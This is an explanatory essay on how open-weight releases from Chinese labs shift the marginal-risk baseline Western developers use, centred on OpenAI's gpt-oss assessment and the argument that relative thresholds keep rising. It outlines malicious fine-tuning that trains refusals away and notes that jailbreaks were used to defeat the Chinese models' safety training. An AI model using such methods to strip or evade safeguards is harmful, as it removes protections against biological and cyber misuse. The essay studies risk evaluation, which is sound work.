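# How Chinese open-weight releases affect what Western developers may publish

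## Open weights, marginal risk and the choice of baseline

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba (maker of Qwen) and Moonshot AI (maker of Kimi) have published many of them, and Western developers including Meta, Mistral and OpenAI have published others. Developers deciding whether to publish a new model often judge it by the danger it would add to what people can already download. Each new Chinese model adds to what people can download, so it may widen what a Western developer can publish even though the rule stays the same. The size of this effect depends on what the developer compares its model with.

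### What publishing the weights changes

A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and lets customers send requests can read those requests, refuse some of them, close accounts or withdraw the model. It gives up these powers if it publishes the weights.

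*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) lists five properties that separate open models from hosted ones. More people get access, users can customise the model more deeply, and they can run it on their own hardware. The developer cannot take the model back or monitor how people use it.

A developer can ask download sites to stop distributing a model, but this does not recall the copies people already hold, which keep working and can be shared through peer-to-peer networks. Restricting who may download a model does not help much either. Meta restricted access to LLaMA 1 in March 2023 but could not enforce the restrictions. Kapoor and colleagues call the open release of weights irreversible.

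Developers cannot monitor the use of an open-weight model in most settings, because someone who runs it on a private machine or rented cloud servers leaves them no record. Companies that host open models for others know which models they run, and a developer could arrange some supervision with them, but someone who wants to hide their use can avoid these companies.

Third, a developer that releases weights loses control over the model's safeguards. Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but a user who has the weights can remove the refusals with a little further training (fine-tuning). Some developers also let customers fine-tune hosted models through an interface, which can remove refusals in the same way, but the developer can close that interface.

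The same properties produce the benefits of open models. A hospital can process patient records without sending them to anyone, and a researcher can repeat an experiment on a model that its developer would otherwise have retired. Some practical barriers remain after publication, such as the cost of hardware and the skill needed to use it. But because publication is irreversible, the risk estimate made before release matters more. A company that underestimates the risk of a hosted model can correct the mistake the following week, but it cannot recall published weights. The published model also becomes part of the baseline against which later developers compare their own.

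### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

Since late 2023 the companies that build the most capable models have published safety frameworks, which set out in advance which abilities would call for extra protection. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) describes how they work. The Forum is an industry body whose members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) all have such a framework. A framework typically has two stages. The company first tests whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability such as being able to help a person with little skill build a chemical weapon. If it has, the company then judges whether its safeguards reduce the risk enough for release. The second stage is much harder to pass for open weights, because users can remove many of the safeguards that a hosted model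 relies on. At the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set such thresholds, including one Chinese developer, Zhipu.ai (Campos et al., 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*).

Capability thresholds are a proxy for risk, which companies would rather measure directly. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, contrast them with risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and severity of harm itself. Other industries already use risk thresholds. In US aviation, failures that would prevent a safe landing should not occur more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. AI developers have no comparable numbers, and Campos and colleagues count the lack of a well-defined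 risk tolerance among the main defects of the frameworks. Koessler and colleagues think that estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to determine whether a model should be released. They still advise companies to define risk thresholds and use them to help set capability thresholds, but to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

As an example of a risk threshold, they suggest that the likelihood of criminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of damage might not be allowed to rise by more than a certain number of percentage points. This rule is incomplete until someone specifies the baseline from which the rise is measured, a difficulty that recurs throughout the rest of this subject.

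### Absolute and marginal risk

Let E be the set of models that are available to anyone who wants them. Let R(E) be the total harm to expect over, say, a year in a world that contains those models: for each harmful event, its probability times its severity, added up over all events. R(E) is the absolute risk. If a developer publishes a further model m, the set grows to E ∪ {m}, the old models together with the new one. The marginal risk of m is the difference that this makes:

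**marginal risk of m = R(E ∪ {m}) − R(E)**

Everything else, including search engines, laboratory suppliers, spam filters and the police, is the same in both terms. The difference can be negative if m helps defenders more than attackers. The difference doesn't show how large R(E) is, so a model can have zero marginal risk even when the existing risk is far too high.

The main reason to work with the difference is that the developer is deciding about m, and holding m back can prevent only the harm that m would add. If a model repeats what an encyclopaedia already contains about a pathogen, withholding it protects nobody and leaves its legitimate users worse off. Kapoor and colleagues use this case to explain how researchers reached opposite conclusions about biological risk from similar facts. One group showed that open language models give accurate information about viruses that could cause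 a pandemic, and another showed that the same information is on the internet.

The other reason is measurement. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that catastrophes are rare and depend heavily on circumstances, so there is little data from which to estimate R(E). A comparison can still be informative when both absolute numbers are uncertain. For example, researchers can give two groups of volunteers the same task, one with the model and one without, and count the successes in each group without knowing how many people would ever attempt the task in practice. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) starts from a related problem in ordinary organisations. A firm that wants to replace an existing process with an AI system often cannot establish the correct answers for grading either one, because outcomes come late, cost too much to check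 or never become known, but it can still compare the two. Releasing weights differs from such a replacement because the new model adds to the models already available, whereas replacing a process removes the old process's risk.

Some people reject this reasoning altogether. The LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* calls it an excuse to go on building dangerous systems. It compares this to a laboratory that does risky virus research with poor security and estimates a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Most people would think it a poor defence that other laboratories are careless too.

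A comment under the post describes three developers, each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%, with all three developers and 96% with only two. Each developer can therefore correctly say that, given the other two, it adds only 3.2 percentage points. Those three contributions total 9.6 points, which leaves 89.6 points not attributed to any developer. Counting the developers in order of arrival gives shares of 80, 16 and 3.2 points, which do add up to 99.2, but the third developer then looks almost harmless only because it came third.

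Courts have faced the same problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who spent a career in five asbestos mines, where the dust from any two would have been enough to cause the cancer. Each mining company can argue that its own precautions would not have prevented the cancer, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold each of them liable.

The formula does give the effect of one decision when all the others are settled. But the objections show that even if a developer is right that its decision added little risk, this is weak evidence that the decision is acceptable, or that anyone should be content with the resulting total risk.

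### The six-part framework

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues published the most influential attempt to turn the comparison into a procedure. They borrowed from threat modelling, the computer security practice of writing down who might attack a system and how, and proposed six steps for assessing any claim that open models increase a particular kind of misuse. They tried the steps on the automated search for software flaws and on the use of image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent.

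| Step | Automated search for software flaws | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat and the people behind it | Hackers, small groups or states look for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target acquaintances and public figures |
| 2. Describe the existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated testing tools, some of them free | Photoshop and face-swapping tools exist; users of one Telegram bot made over 100,000 images |
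| 3. Describe the existing defences without open models | Layered protection, patches, rewards for people who report flaws | Platforms can remove images; the software itself has spread too far to control |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Users fine-tune open models to depict specific people; real victims |
| 5. Ask how easily society can defend itself against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | The models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop their spread; action against specially tuned models is possible |
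| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders keep their advantage in tools and continue to invest | Models already published will remain in misuse, however safe later ones are |

In terms of the formula, steps 2 and 3 describe R(E), step 4 the difference that open models make, and step 5 how far that difference shrinks once people react to it. In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low in the software case and considerable in the image case. The software conclusion assumes, as they state in step 6, that the balance between attack and defence would not shift dramatically as models improved. Anyone applying that conclusion to a newer model has to check the assumption again.

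They also applied the steps to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They noted that an incomplete study may be correct in everything it contains, but it does not establish on its own whether open models have made society less safe. In the literature of that time, "no evidence of marginal risk" often meant that nobody had measured it.

The paper that introduced the framework states three limits. The framework offers no way to weigh a release's benefits against its risks, so it is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It covers only risks that someone has already thought of. It can also show where coordination is needed, for example between model developers and the platforms on which abusive images circulate, but it cannot make that coordination happen.

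Steps 2 and 3 of the framework concern a world without open models. Kapoor and colleagues were examining open models as a class, so the natural comparison was with closed models and older technology such as web search. A developer deciding whether to release one model faces a narrower question, because other open models are already available. If it includes those models in the baseline, its estimate of marginal risk will be different and usually smaller. Kapoor and colleagues allow for other baselines, even hypothetical ones, and give the example of releasing the same model through a restricted interface. But the evidence they collected does not address the narrower comparison.

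President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of models with widely available weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published that report in July 2024. NTIA also assessed open weights in terms of marginal risk. It advised against restricting them at that time, but recommended that the government monitor the evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

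### Fixed and moving baselines

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Chen and Alaga, 2025), a workshop paper also titled *Marginal Risk Relative to What?*, addresses this ambiguity by separating two kinds of baseline. A "pre-AI" baseline is a fixed baseline that excludes modern AI systems; it might include only the technology of 2023. A "post-AI" baseline includes the models already available that do most to enable harm, so it is a moving baseline that changes whenever someone publishes a more dangerous model.

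E₀ is what was available at the chosen date, and E is what is available today. With a fixed baseline, the developer estimates R(E₀ ∪ {m}) − R(E₀). With a moving baseline, it estimates R(E ∪ {m}) − R(E). Both results are marginal risks, and readers cannot interpret either one unless the report names the baseline.

In an invented example, a novice attempting a dangerous procedure would succeed 5% of the time with the internet alone, 12% with the best open model now available, and 13% with a Western developer's new model. Publishing the new model therefore adds 8 percentage points against the fixed baseline of the internet alone, but only 1 point against the moving baseline of the best available open model.

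Suppose the developer may not publish anything that adds more than 5 points, and that a Chinese company released the 12% model only last month. Before that, the best open model was no better than the internet, so two months ago the Western model added 8 points on either baseline and failed the test. Today it still fails against the fixed baseline but passes easily against the moving one, although neither the model nor the wording of the rule has changed. A weaker model that brought the novice to 11% would add 6 points against the internet and none against the Chinese model.

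Both figures are correct, but they serve different purposes. The 1 point is the increase in a novice's chance of success that the developer could prevent by withholding its model, provided that novices know of the existing model and would use it. The 8 points are the total increase since before such models existed, and 7 of them were there before this release. The developer needs the first figure to judge what its restraint would achieve. That figure is nearly useless to a government judging whether the situation has become intolerable, which needs the second or, better still, the 13% together with an idea of how many people will try. With a hundred attempts a year, the expected number of successes is 5 without such models, 12 with the existing model and 13 once the new one is released.

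The Frontier Model Forum sets out the practical case for and against each baseline. A fixed baseline is consistent and clear, but it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum doubts that companies could sustain it without standards that bind the whole industry. A fixed baseline also ignores changes in a threat after 2023 that have nothing to do with AI. A moving baseline follows such changes, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep", the build-up of total risk through steps that each look small. It also lets an irresponsible developer shift the baseline for everyone else. Because the Forum speaks for the companies that have to choose, its worry about handicapped developers is unsurprising, and its admission that a moving baseline has weaknesses is more telling.

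Williams and colleagues find several baselines in use: human performance on a task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. If a company always compares a new model with its own previous one, its baseline moves even when competitors release nothing. Some companies combine these types. As of June 2025, according to the Forum, Anthropic used a fixed baseline of 2023 when it first assessed a model's risk, and allowed a comparison with other developers when it decided which safeguards to require. When OpenAI published its gpt-oss models later that year, it compared them with open models from DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen.

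Chen and Alaga find that companies do not consistently state which baseline they are using. They ask developers to state it, to disclose more about the factors that drive risk, and to prepare ways of reducing total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Stating the baseline takes almost no effort, and that alone would let a reader tell the 8 from the 1. A year later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still describes baselines that differ between developers and shift over time. It contrasts them with mature safety-critical industries, most of which test their systems against set criteria within a stable baseline.

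### How transport regulators use comparison

Other industries also compare new systems with existing ones, and some use a moving baseline. The best-known example is GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "at least as good overall"), a principle of European transport regulation under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Its details suggest that it is not a precedent for the AI developers, despite the apparent similarity.

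France has written a version of the principle, called GAME ("at least equivalent overall"), into *Décret n° 2017-440* (2017), which covers the safety of trams, metros and other guided public transport. A new system must be at least as safe for passengers, staff and third parties as existing systems, and the comparison must take account of operating experience and progress in good engineering practice. *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from the state technical service STRMTG, explains how a builder can prove this. The builder must choose a reference system that has a good operating record and that the state's inspection services accept. The builder must also know that system's configuration and limits thoroughly and identify every difference between it and the new system. For projects that need authorisation, an independent approved body evaluates the safety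 case.

The builder can follow relevant engineering standards where they exist, and uses comparison only where they are lacking. If nothing comparable exists, the builder has to analyse the risks directly. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), the corresponding guide for automated road vehicles, likewise allows a developer without a comparable system to establish safety through a dedicated study.

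In its 2022 guide, STRMTG forbids builders from counting avoided road accidents in a new tram line's favour. Trams are safer than cars, so a line that draws people out of their cars may save lives. But STRMTG says that counting those avoided accidents would inevitably reduce the safety of future systems. Almost any tram would pass if builders could compare it with the most dangerous alternative.

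The choice of a reference model for open weights has no such supervision. A model becomes the reference by being available and capable, and the less its developer did to make it safe, the easier the comparison is to pass. No inspector has to accept the choice, and often nobody outside the company making the comparison checks the result. In transport, better engineering raises the standard for the next builder, but with a moving baseline for open weights, a more dangerous model on the download sites lowers it. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more people. The regulator could also ground the competitor's aircraft, whereas nobody can withdraw a model that thousands of people have copied.

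Finally, the French decree applies to everyone who builds a tram line in France, whereas safety frameworks apply only to the companies that choose to write them. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025. The Shanghai AI Lab was the only Chinese organisation on the list, which did not include Zhipu.ai, although it had signed the commitments in Seoul. A company without a published framework may still test its models carefully, but its competitors have no written limit to help them predict what it will release. This leaves open what happens to a moving baseline when some developers do not apply the rule.

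## How OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. The larger one has about 117 billion parameters, fits on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and performs nearly as well as o4-mini, a hosted model OpenAI offered at the time. Before the release, OpenAI compared the larger model with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the company's conclusions, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments behind them. Wallace, Watkins and their colleagues all worked at OpenAI, so nearly all the evidence comes from the company that was deciding whether to publish.

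### The two questions

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two capability thresholds, High and the more severe Critical. They apply to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. A model reaches High in biology if it can give novices meaningful help they would not have without it, enabling them to create a known biological threat.

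OpenAI first tested the release version of gpt-oss-120b and found it below High in all three areas. This is weak reassurance for an open-weight model. Wallace and colleagues point out that developers of earlier open models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated possible harm from how often the released version refused dangerous requests, but a determined attacker can train the refusals away. OpenAI therefore investigated two more questions.

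OpenAI asked two questions about releasing gpt-oss-120b. The first was whether an attacker could fine-tune the model until it reached High capability in biology or cybersecurity, which does not depend on what other developers have published. The second was whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities available in open models. That required a comparison with what DeepSeek and others had already released, so the baseline can change as developers release new models.

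OpenAI answered no to both questions. Its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the fine-tuning experiments and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area. On the marginal question, OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b.

Wallace and colleagues write that they gave more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases to how much the model would add to the risk from existing technology, because a developer can do little once the weights are out. That is just as much a reason to estimate the total risk carefully, so it does not quite support their choice. The better argument for the comparison is that withholding gpt-oss could prevent only the harm it would add.

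### Malicious fine-tuning

To answer the absolute question, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss further before its release to estimate how harmful someone else could make it. They call this method malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They did not release the resulting weights and described the procedure only in outline.

OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for training models, the ability to collect specialised data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing time. It also assumed that the attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Someone who could do that would not need OpenAI's model, so the exercise would have little point without this restriction.

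MFT had two parts, both using reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. In the first part, the researchers rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its scores on general benchmarks. In the second part, they tried to make it more capable in each field. For biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialised data. For cybersecurity, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, where players break into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string of text. They left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was not close to High in that field and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

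The training had a substantial effect in biology, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. In cybersecurity it had almost no effect. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing did not help either, as the trained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. Wallace and colleagues also tested repeated attempts and estimated that the model would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. An attacker might manage that many when searching public code for flaws, but hardly when trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

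It is uncertain how close this comes to a true worst case. Wallace and colleagues list several possible shortcomings: their training data were small and incomplete, their tools were basic, and they did not repeat pre-training, the earlier and much larger stage of training, with the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out. They found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose training data OpenAI had not filtered in the same way, and suggested that restoring the material might not give an attacker quick gains. But they acknowledge in their limitations that it could bring further gains.

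MFT is also limited to the best methods available at release, however much effort goes into it. The weights remain in circulation as methods improve, so a model that was only just below High at release may later reach it.

### The results

Most of the biology tests covered general laboratory work rather than weapons, because knowing how to find out why an experiment failed is useful for both. In the table, "tacit knowledge" means practical knowledge that people usually pick up by working in a field and rarely write down. The comparisons come from Wallace and colleagues, except the 3-point gap on professional challenges, which comes from the model card.

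| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b against OpenAI o3 | Against the Chinese open models |
|---|---|---|
| Long questions on the stages of creating a biological threat | Lower | Within noise of all three |
| Multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge | 1 point higher | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in published laboratory procedures) | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
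| TroubleshootingBench (finding errors in unpublished procedures) | Lower | Better than all three, by a statistically significant margin |
| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing; Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking not included |
| Professional capture-the-flag challenges | 3 points lower | No comparison |
| Cyber ranges (attacks on a simulated network) | Both 0% without hints | No comparison |

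The absolute conclusion depends on the comparison with o3 in the middle column. OpenAI had already judged o3, one of its strongest hosted models, to be below High, and gpt-oss did worse than o3 on nearly everything even after MFT. It led only on tacit knowledge, by one point, and the model card shows o3 ahead on that test. Wallace and colleagues used a slightly earlier version of gpt-oss, so the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable, and a one-point difference means little in either.

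In cybersecurity the margin was wide. Wallace and colleagues expect that a professional could complete all five of the simulated networks, four of which they class as easy, and no model completed one unaided. (According to the model card hints did not help either, whereas the paper reports 0% only for attempts without them.)

The margin was much narrower in biology. OpenAI had earlier assessed o3 on four biology tests, and it outperformed human experts on all but ProtocolQA. Every model in the comparison scored below both the expert baseline (54%) and the median expert (42%) on ProtocolQA, and below the expert mark of 36.4% on the new TroubleshootingBench. The finding that gpt-oss was below High therefore depended largely on its weakness at troubleshooting laboratory procedures. At the time, OpenAI was treating ChatGPT agent as High in biology, and had published the agent's safety documentation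 less than three weeks before it released gpt-oss.

The right-hand column supports the marginal conclusion less evenly than the summary suggests. A Chinese model came close to gpt-oss on three of OpenAI's four tests, but gpt-oss was clearly ahead on TroubleshootingBench, even before MFT. That test deserves more than a quarter of the weight because experts wrote it from procedures they had used themselves and that aren't available online, so no model could have memorised the answers from the internet. However, part of the lead may come from browsing, which OpenAI gave to its own models but not to the Chinese ones.

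### How OpenAI built the baseline

OpenAI began by comparing gpt-oss only with DeepSeek R1-0528. Partway through the assessment, Alibaba released Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, and OpenAI added both. SecureBio had finished its analysis by then, so its tests cover only DeepSeek. OpenAI made the later comparisons itself.

SecureBio had found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better than DeepSeek's model, by about 3 to 5 points on the automated tests. After adding Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 to the comparison, OpenAI wrote that these models had "advanced to a level such that" gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art. gpt-oss had not become any safer, but it added less to what was already available because two Chinese companies had published better models.

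It is hard to tell whether OpenAI would have reached a different conclusion a few weeks earlier, because it did not define "significantly" or say by how much a new model may exceed the best existing one. Wallace and colleagues note that some of their tests have confidence intervals several points wide, so a lead of 3 to 5 points is not large, though averaging over four tests makes it more reliable. OpenAI could have called that lead insignificant too. Because it did not fix a number in advance, nobody outside the company can say how large a lead would have been too big.

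All three open models that OpenAI compared with gpt-oss in its published biology results are Chinese, so without them the comparison would have had no open-weight baseline.

OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss that it had seriously tried to make dangerous, through malicious fine-tuning (MFT), with the Chinese models more or less as released. Wallace and colleagues say they lacked the capacity to apply MFT to the Chinese models, and they acknowledge that the comparison therefore underestimates what an attacker could do with those models.

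This error is on the cautious side for OpenAI's question, because if Kimi K2 would have scored higher after MFT, the true baseline was higher than the measured one and gpt-oss added less than it seemed to. Wallace and colleagues also argue that most of the differences in set-up favoured gpt-oss, so where another model still beat it, that model really was more capable.

The same error could understate the absolute risk. If malicious fine-tuning substantially improved gpt-oss's performance in biology, it might do the same for Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, and one of them might then come closer to the High threshold than gpt-oss did. OpenAI's results don't rule this out. They show that gpt-oss adds little to what is already available, but not how dangerous the available models are.

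Browsing and refusals also complicated the comparison. OpenAI ran the Chinese models without a browser in its own tests. To estimate how much one would help, Wallace and colleagues used Perplexity Deep Research, a commercial product that its makers had implied was built on DeepSeek R1. OpenAI concedes that the browsing set-up used for DeepSeek's model in SecureBio's tests introduced some uncertainty. The Chinese models also refused some of the questions about biological threats, so the researchers had to use jailbreaks, prompts written to defeat a model's safety training. OpenAI did not mention the jailbreaks in the first version of the model card but added a sentence about them later. Readers need this information because a model that refuses to answer scores zero, as does one that does not know the answer.

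The baseline was also a composite. OpenAI found that no open model consistently did better than the rest, and concluded that on most tests at least one came close to gpt-oss, though not necessarily the same one each time. This is reasonable if an attacker can switch models for each task, as someone with enough hardware could. But it makes the baseline somewhat stronger than any single model in it, and nobody tested such a combination.

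### Scores as a substitute for risk

OpenAI compared the models' test scores rather than their expected harm. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only scores and that other factors could matter, such as how easily people can fine-tune and run a model or how often it makes things up.

The gpt-oss models are comparatively easy to run. The larger one needs a single graphics processor of a kind that companies can rent, and the smaller one works with 16 gigabytes of memory. If an equally capable rival needs far more hardware, publishing gpt-oss gives more people access to the same ability, even if its scores are no higher. However, gpt-oss-120b gave wrong answers to 78% of the questions in one test of factual knowledge taken without a browser, slightly more than o4-mini. Such a model is less useful to a novice who cannot recognise a wrong answer.

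Counting the tests on which a rival comes close is also a weak way to measure how much a new model adds to risk. Suppose a project has two steps, and a novice using the best existing model succeeds at the first 80% of the time and at the second 20%, so that 16% of attempts at the whole project succeed. A new model that adds 5 points at the easy step raises this to 17%, but one that adds 5 points at the hard step raises it to 20%. Wallace and colleagues found that their model was furthest behind the experts at correcting laboratory procedures, so that ability resembles the hard step, and it is also where gpt-oss had its clearest lead over the Chinese models. A release could therefore increase risk noticeably even if a rival comes close on most tests, though the real gain from gpt-oss may still have been tiny, since written questions do not show whether someone can carry out the work by hand.

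The paper is worded a little more carefully than the model card. Wallace and colleagues conclude that the release may add a small amount of new biological capability but does not significantly advance the frontier, and they caution that their results are noisy. That seems a fair reading of the evidence.

### What the outside reviewers examined

OpenAI asked three outside parties to review its fine-tuning method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. They saw an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. Together they made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI says it acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers had marked urgent.

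In October 2025 METR published its own account of the review. It had made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because that was the one biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts. In response, OpenAI corrected an earlier version of the test that had overestimated performance, reran all the models, and added training data on faulty procedures to MFT. The review therefore improved the evidence by making the scores more accurate and MFT a more serious attempt to reach High. METR counts five of its urgent recommendations as implemented and one as partly addressed. For all 17, it cites OpenAI's figure of nine adopted, though METR's own table adds up to eight.

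OpenAI only partly addressed the urgent recommendation to give clear criteria for classifying a model as High. It has not published the scores or expert baselines that a model would have to exceed. It told METR that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them, the reasoning behind them or how it registered them. It describes classification as a holistic decision that also depends on threat models and safeguards. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below o3, but not that o3 was below High. This is a serious gap, given how close the biology results were.

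OpenAI had set narrow terms for the review. Recommendations had to concern additional tests or ways of drawing out dangerous capabilities, bear on catastrophic risk, and be feasible within 14 business days. METR looked at whether an attacker could fine-tune gpt-oss to High. It did not assess the model's overall abilities, judge the merits of releasing the weights, or consider people with more resources than OpenAI's imagined attacker. METR's example of such people is a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and publishes the result for others to build on.

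METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says that this did not change its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft.

METR's account therefore supports the method behind the absolute test, though METR had a reservation about the threshold. It does not endorse the comparison with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen, which was not the focus of METR's review. SecureBio tested DeepSeek's model, but not the two models whose results decided OpenAI's answer.

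### How much each answer counted

The absolute test alone would most likely have permitted the release. The Preparedness Framework commits OpenAI to safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk from highly capable models, and OpenAI had concluded that gpt-oss would stay below High even in an attacker's hands. The model card describes the comparison as something OpenAI "also chose to investigate", even though the model had not reached High.

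Cybersecurity provides some evidence for this. OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3 on hacking, did not test the Chinese models, and still went ahead with the release. A low absolute result was evidently enough in that area, where the margin was wide.

The comparison probably mattered more in biology, because the margin was thin and the threshold itself was uncertain. If OpenAI's absolute test was wrong and gpt-oss could reach High, the mistake would do less harm with open models of about the same ability already available than if gpt-oss were the first. The Chinese releases therefore made a permitted release easier to defend, although they did not raise any formal limit in this case.

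OpenAI never said whether it would have released gpt-oss anyway or delayed it if the model had been well ahead of every other open model but still below High. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* does not settle the question. In the 2025 abstract, Wallace and colleagues wrote that their results, taken together, "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract for the 2026 ICLR conference instead says the results led them to believe the net new harm was limited. The newer wording puts more emphasis on the marginal finding, but this is one changed clause and may reflect no more than the conventions of an academic conference.

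OpenAI later adapted gpt-oss into gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open models for classifying content, and applied its earlier worst-case estimates to them as well. This is sensible, because the adaptation used no additional biological or cybersecurity data. Estimates of what a model can do in absolute terms still need checking again once attackers have better methods. Later releases from other developers can only make a model's addition to what is available look smaller, so a finding that it adds little does not go out of date in the same way.

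Wallace and colleagues warn that developers of open models should consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, since otherwise a series of releases could push the frontier to High or Critical without any single clear jump. They also expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues at a similar pace, and that safe releases will then need new approaches, such as models that resist harmful fine-tuning and better defences against biological and cyber attacks. The gpt-oss assessment included an absolute test to guard against this gradual build-up, a safeguard that a developer would lack if it only compared its model with DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen.

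## The argument that a relative threshold cannot stay fixed

OpenAI checked gpt-oss against its own High threshold as well as against other open models. If a developer made only the comparison, its release threshold would depend entirely on what other developers had published. Several authors have argued, mostly in a sentence or two, that such a threshold tends to rise and that nothing brings it back down. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

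1. The baseline includes open-weight models from other countries, among them China.
2. Published weights stay available, so the most capable model that anyone can download never becomes less capable.
3. A developer may publish any model up to the baseline, plus some tolerance.
4. Some developers do not apply this rule to their own releases.

The conclusion is that the level of dangerous capability a developer may publish has no upper bound.

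The gpt-oss comparison fits the first three premises fairly well. The open models in OpenAI's published biology results were all Chinese. Nobody can withdraw them, which is the second premise, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says that open-weight models "come with no undo button". OpenAI published gpt-oss even though Wallace and colleagues thought it might add a little biological capability, so OpenAI in effect applied a tolerance above zero without stating one.

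### The rule as a formula

Let C be the highest level of some dangerous capability among the models that anyone can download, c the level of a new model, and d the tolerance. The rule is then:

**a developer may publish the model if c ≤ C + d**

After each release, C becomes the larger of the old C and the new c, so it never falls. A single scale is a simplification, since a model may be good at planning experiments and bad at finding out why one failed, but it is enough to show how the rule behaves.

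If d is zero, a developer that follows the rule can match the best available model but not exceed it, so its releases never raise C. Its limit still rises when a developer that ignores the rule releases a better model. If the previous best was 50 and a foreign developer publishes a model at 56, the limit rises from 50 to 56 the same day. With a safety margin that kept the developer 5 points below the best model, its limit would still rise by the same amount, from 45 to 51.

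If d is above zero, C can rise without any foreign release. A developer publishes a model at C + d, which becomes the new best, and the next developer may then publish at C + 2d. After n such releases, C has risen by n times d. With a tolerance of 2 points, ten releases raise C by 20 points. Nobody has broken the rule, so in this case the argument works without its fourth premise.

One company could climb this way on its own if its earlier models count toward the baseline, and Koessler and colleagues note that it is often unclear whether they do. Excluding them would stop a company from doing this alone, but two companies could still raise the baseline for each other. One could publish at 52, which would allow the other to publish at 54, which would then allow the first to publish at 56.

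The figure of n times d is a maximum, reached only if each release is measured against the one before it. If two developers both compare themselves with a best model at 50 and publish at 52 on the same day, C rises to 52, not 54. The steps may also get smaller if progress slows, and steps of 2, 1, ½ and so on would never add up to more than 4. So "no upper bound" describes what the rule would permit. Forecasting how far C will rise would require further assumptions about how fast models improve.

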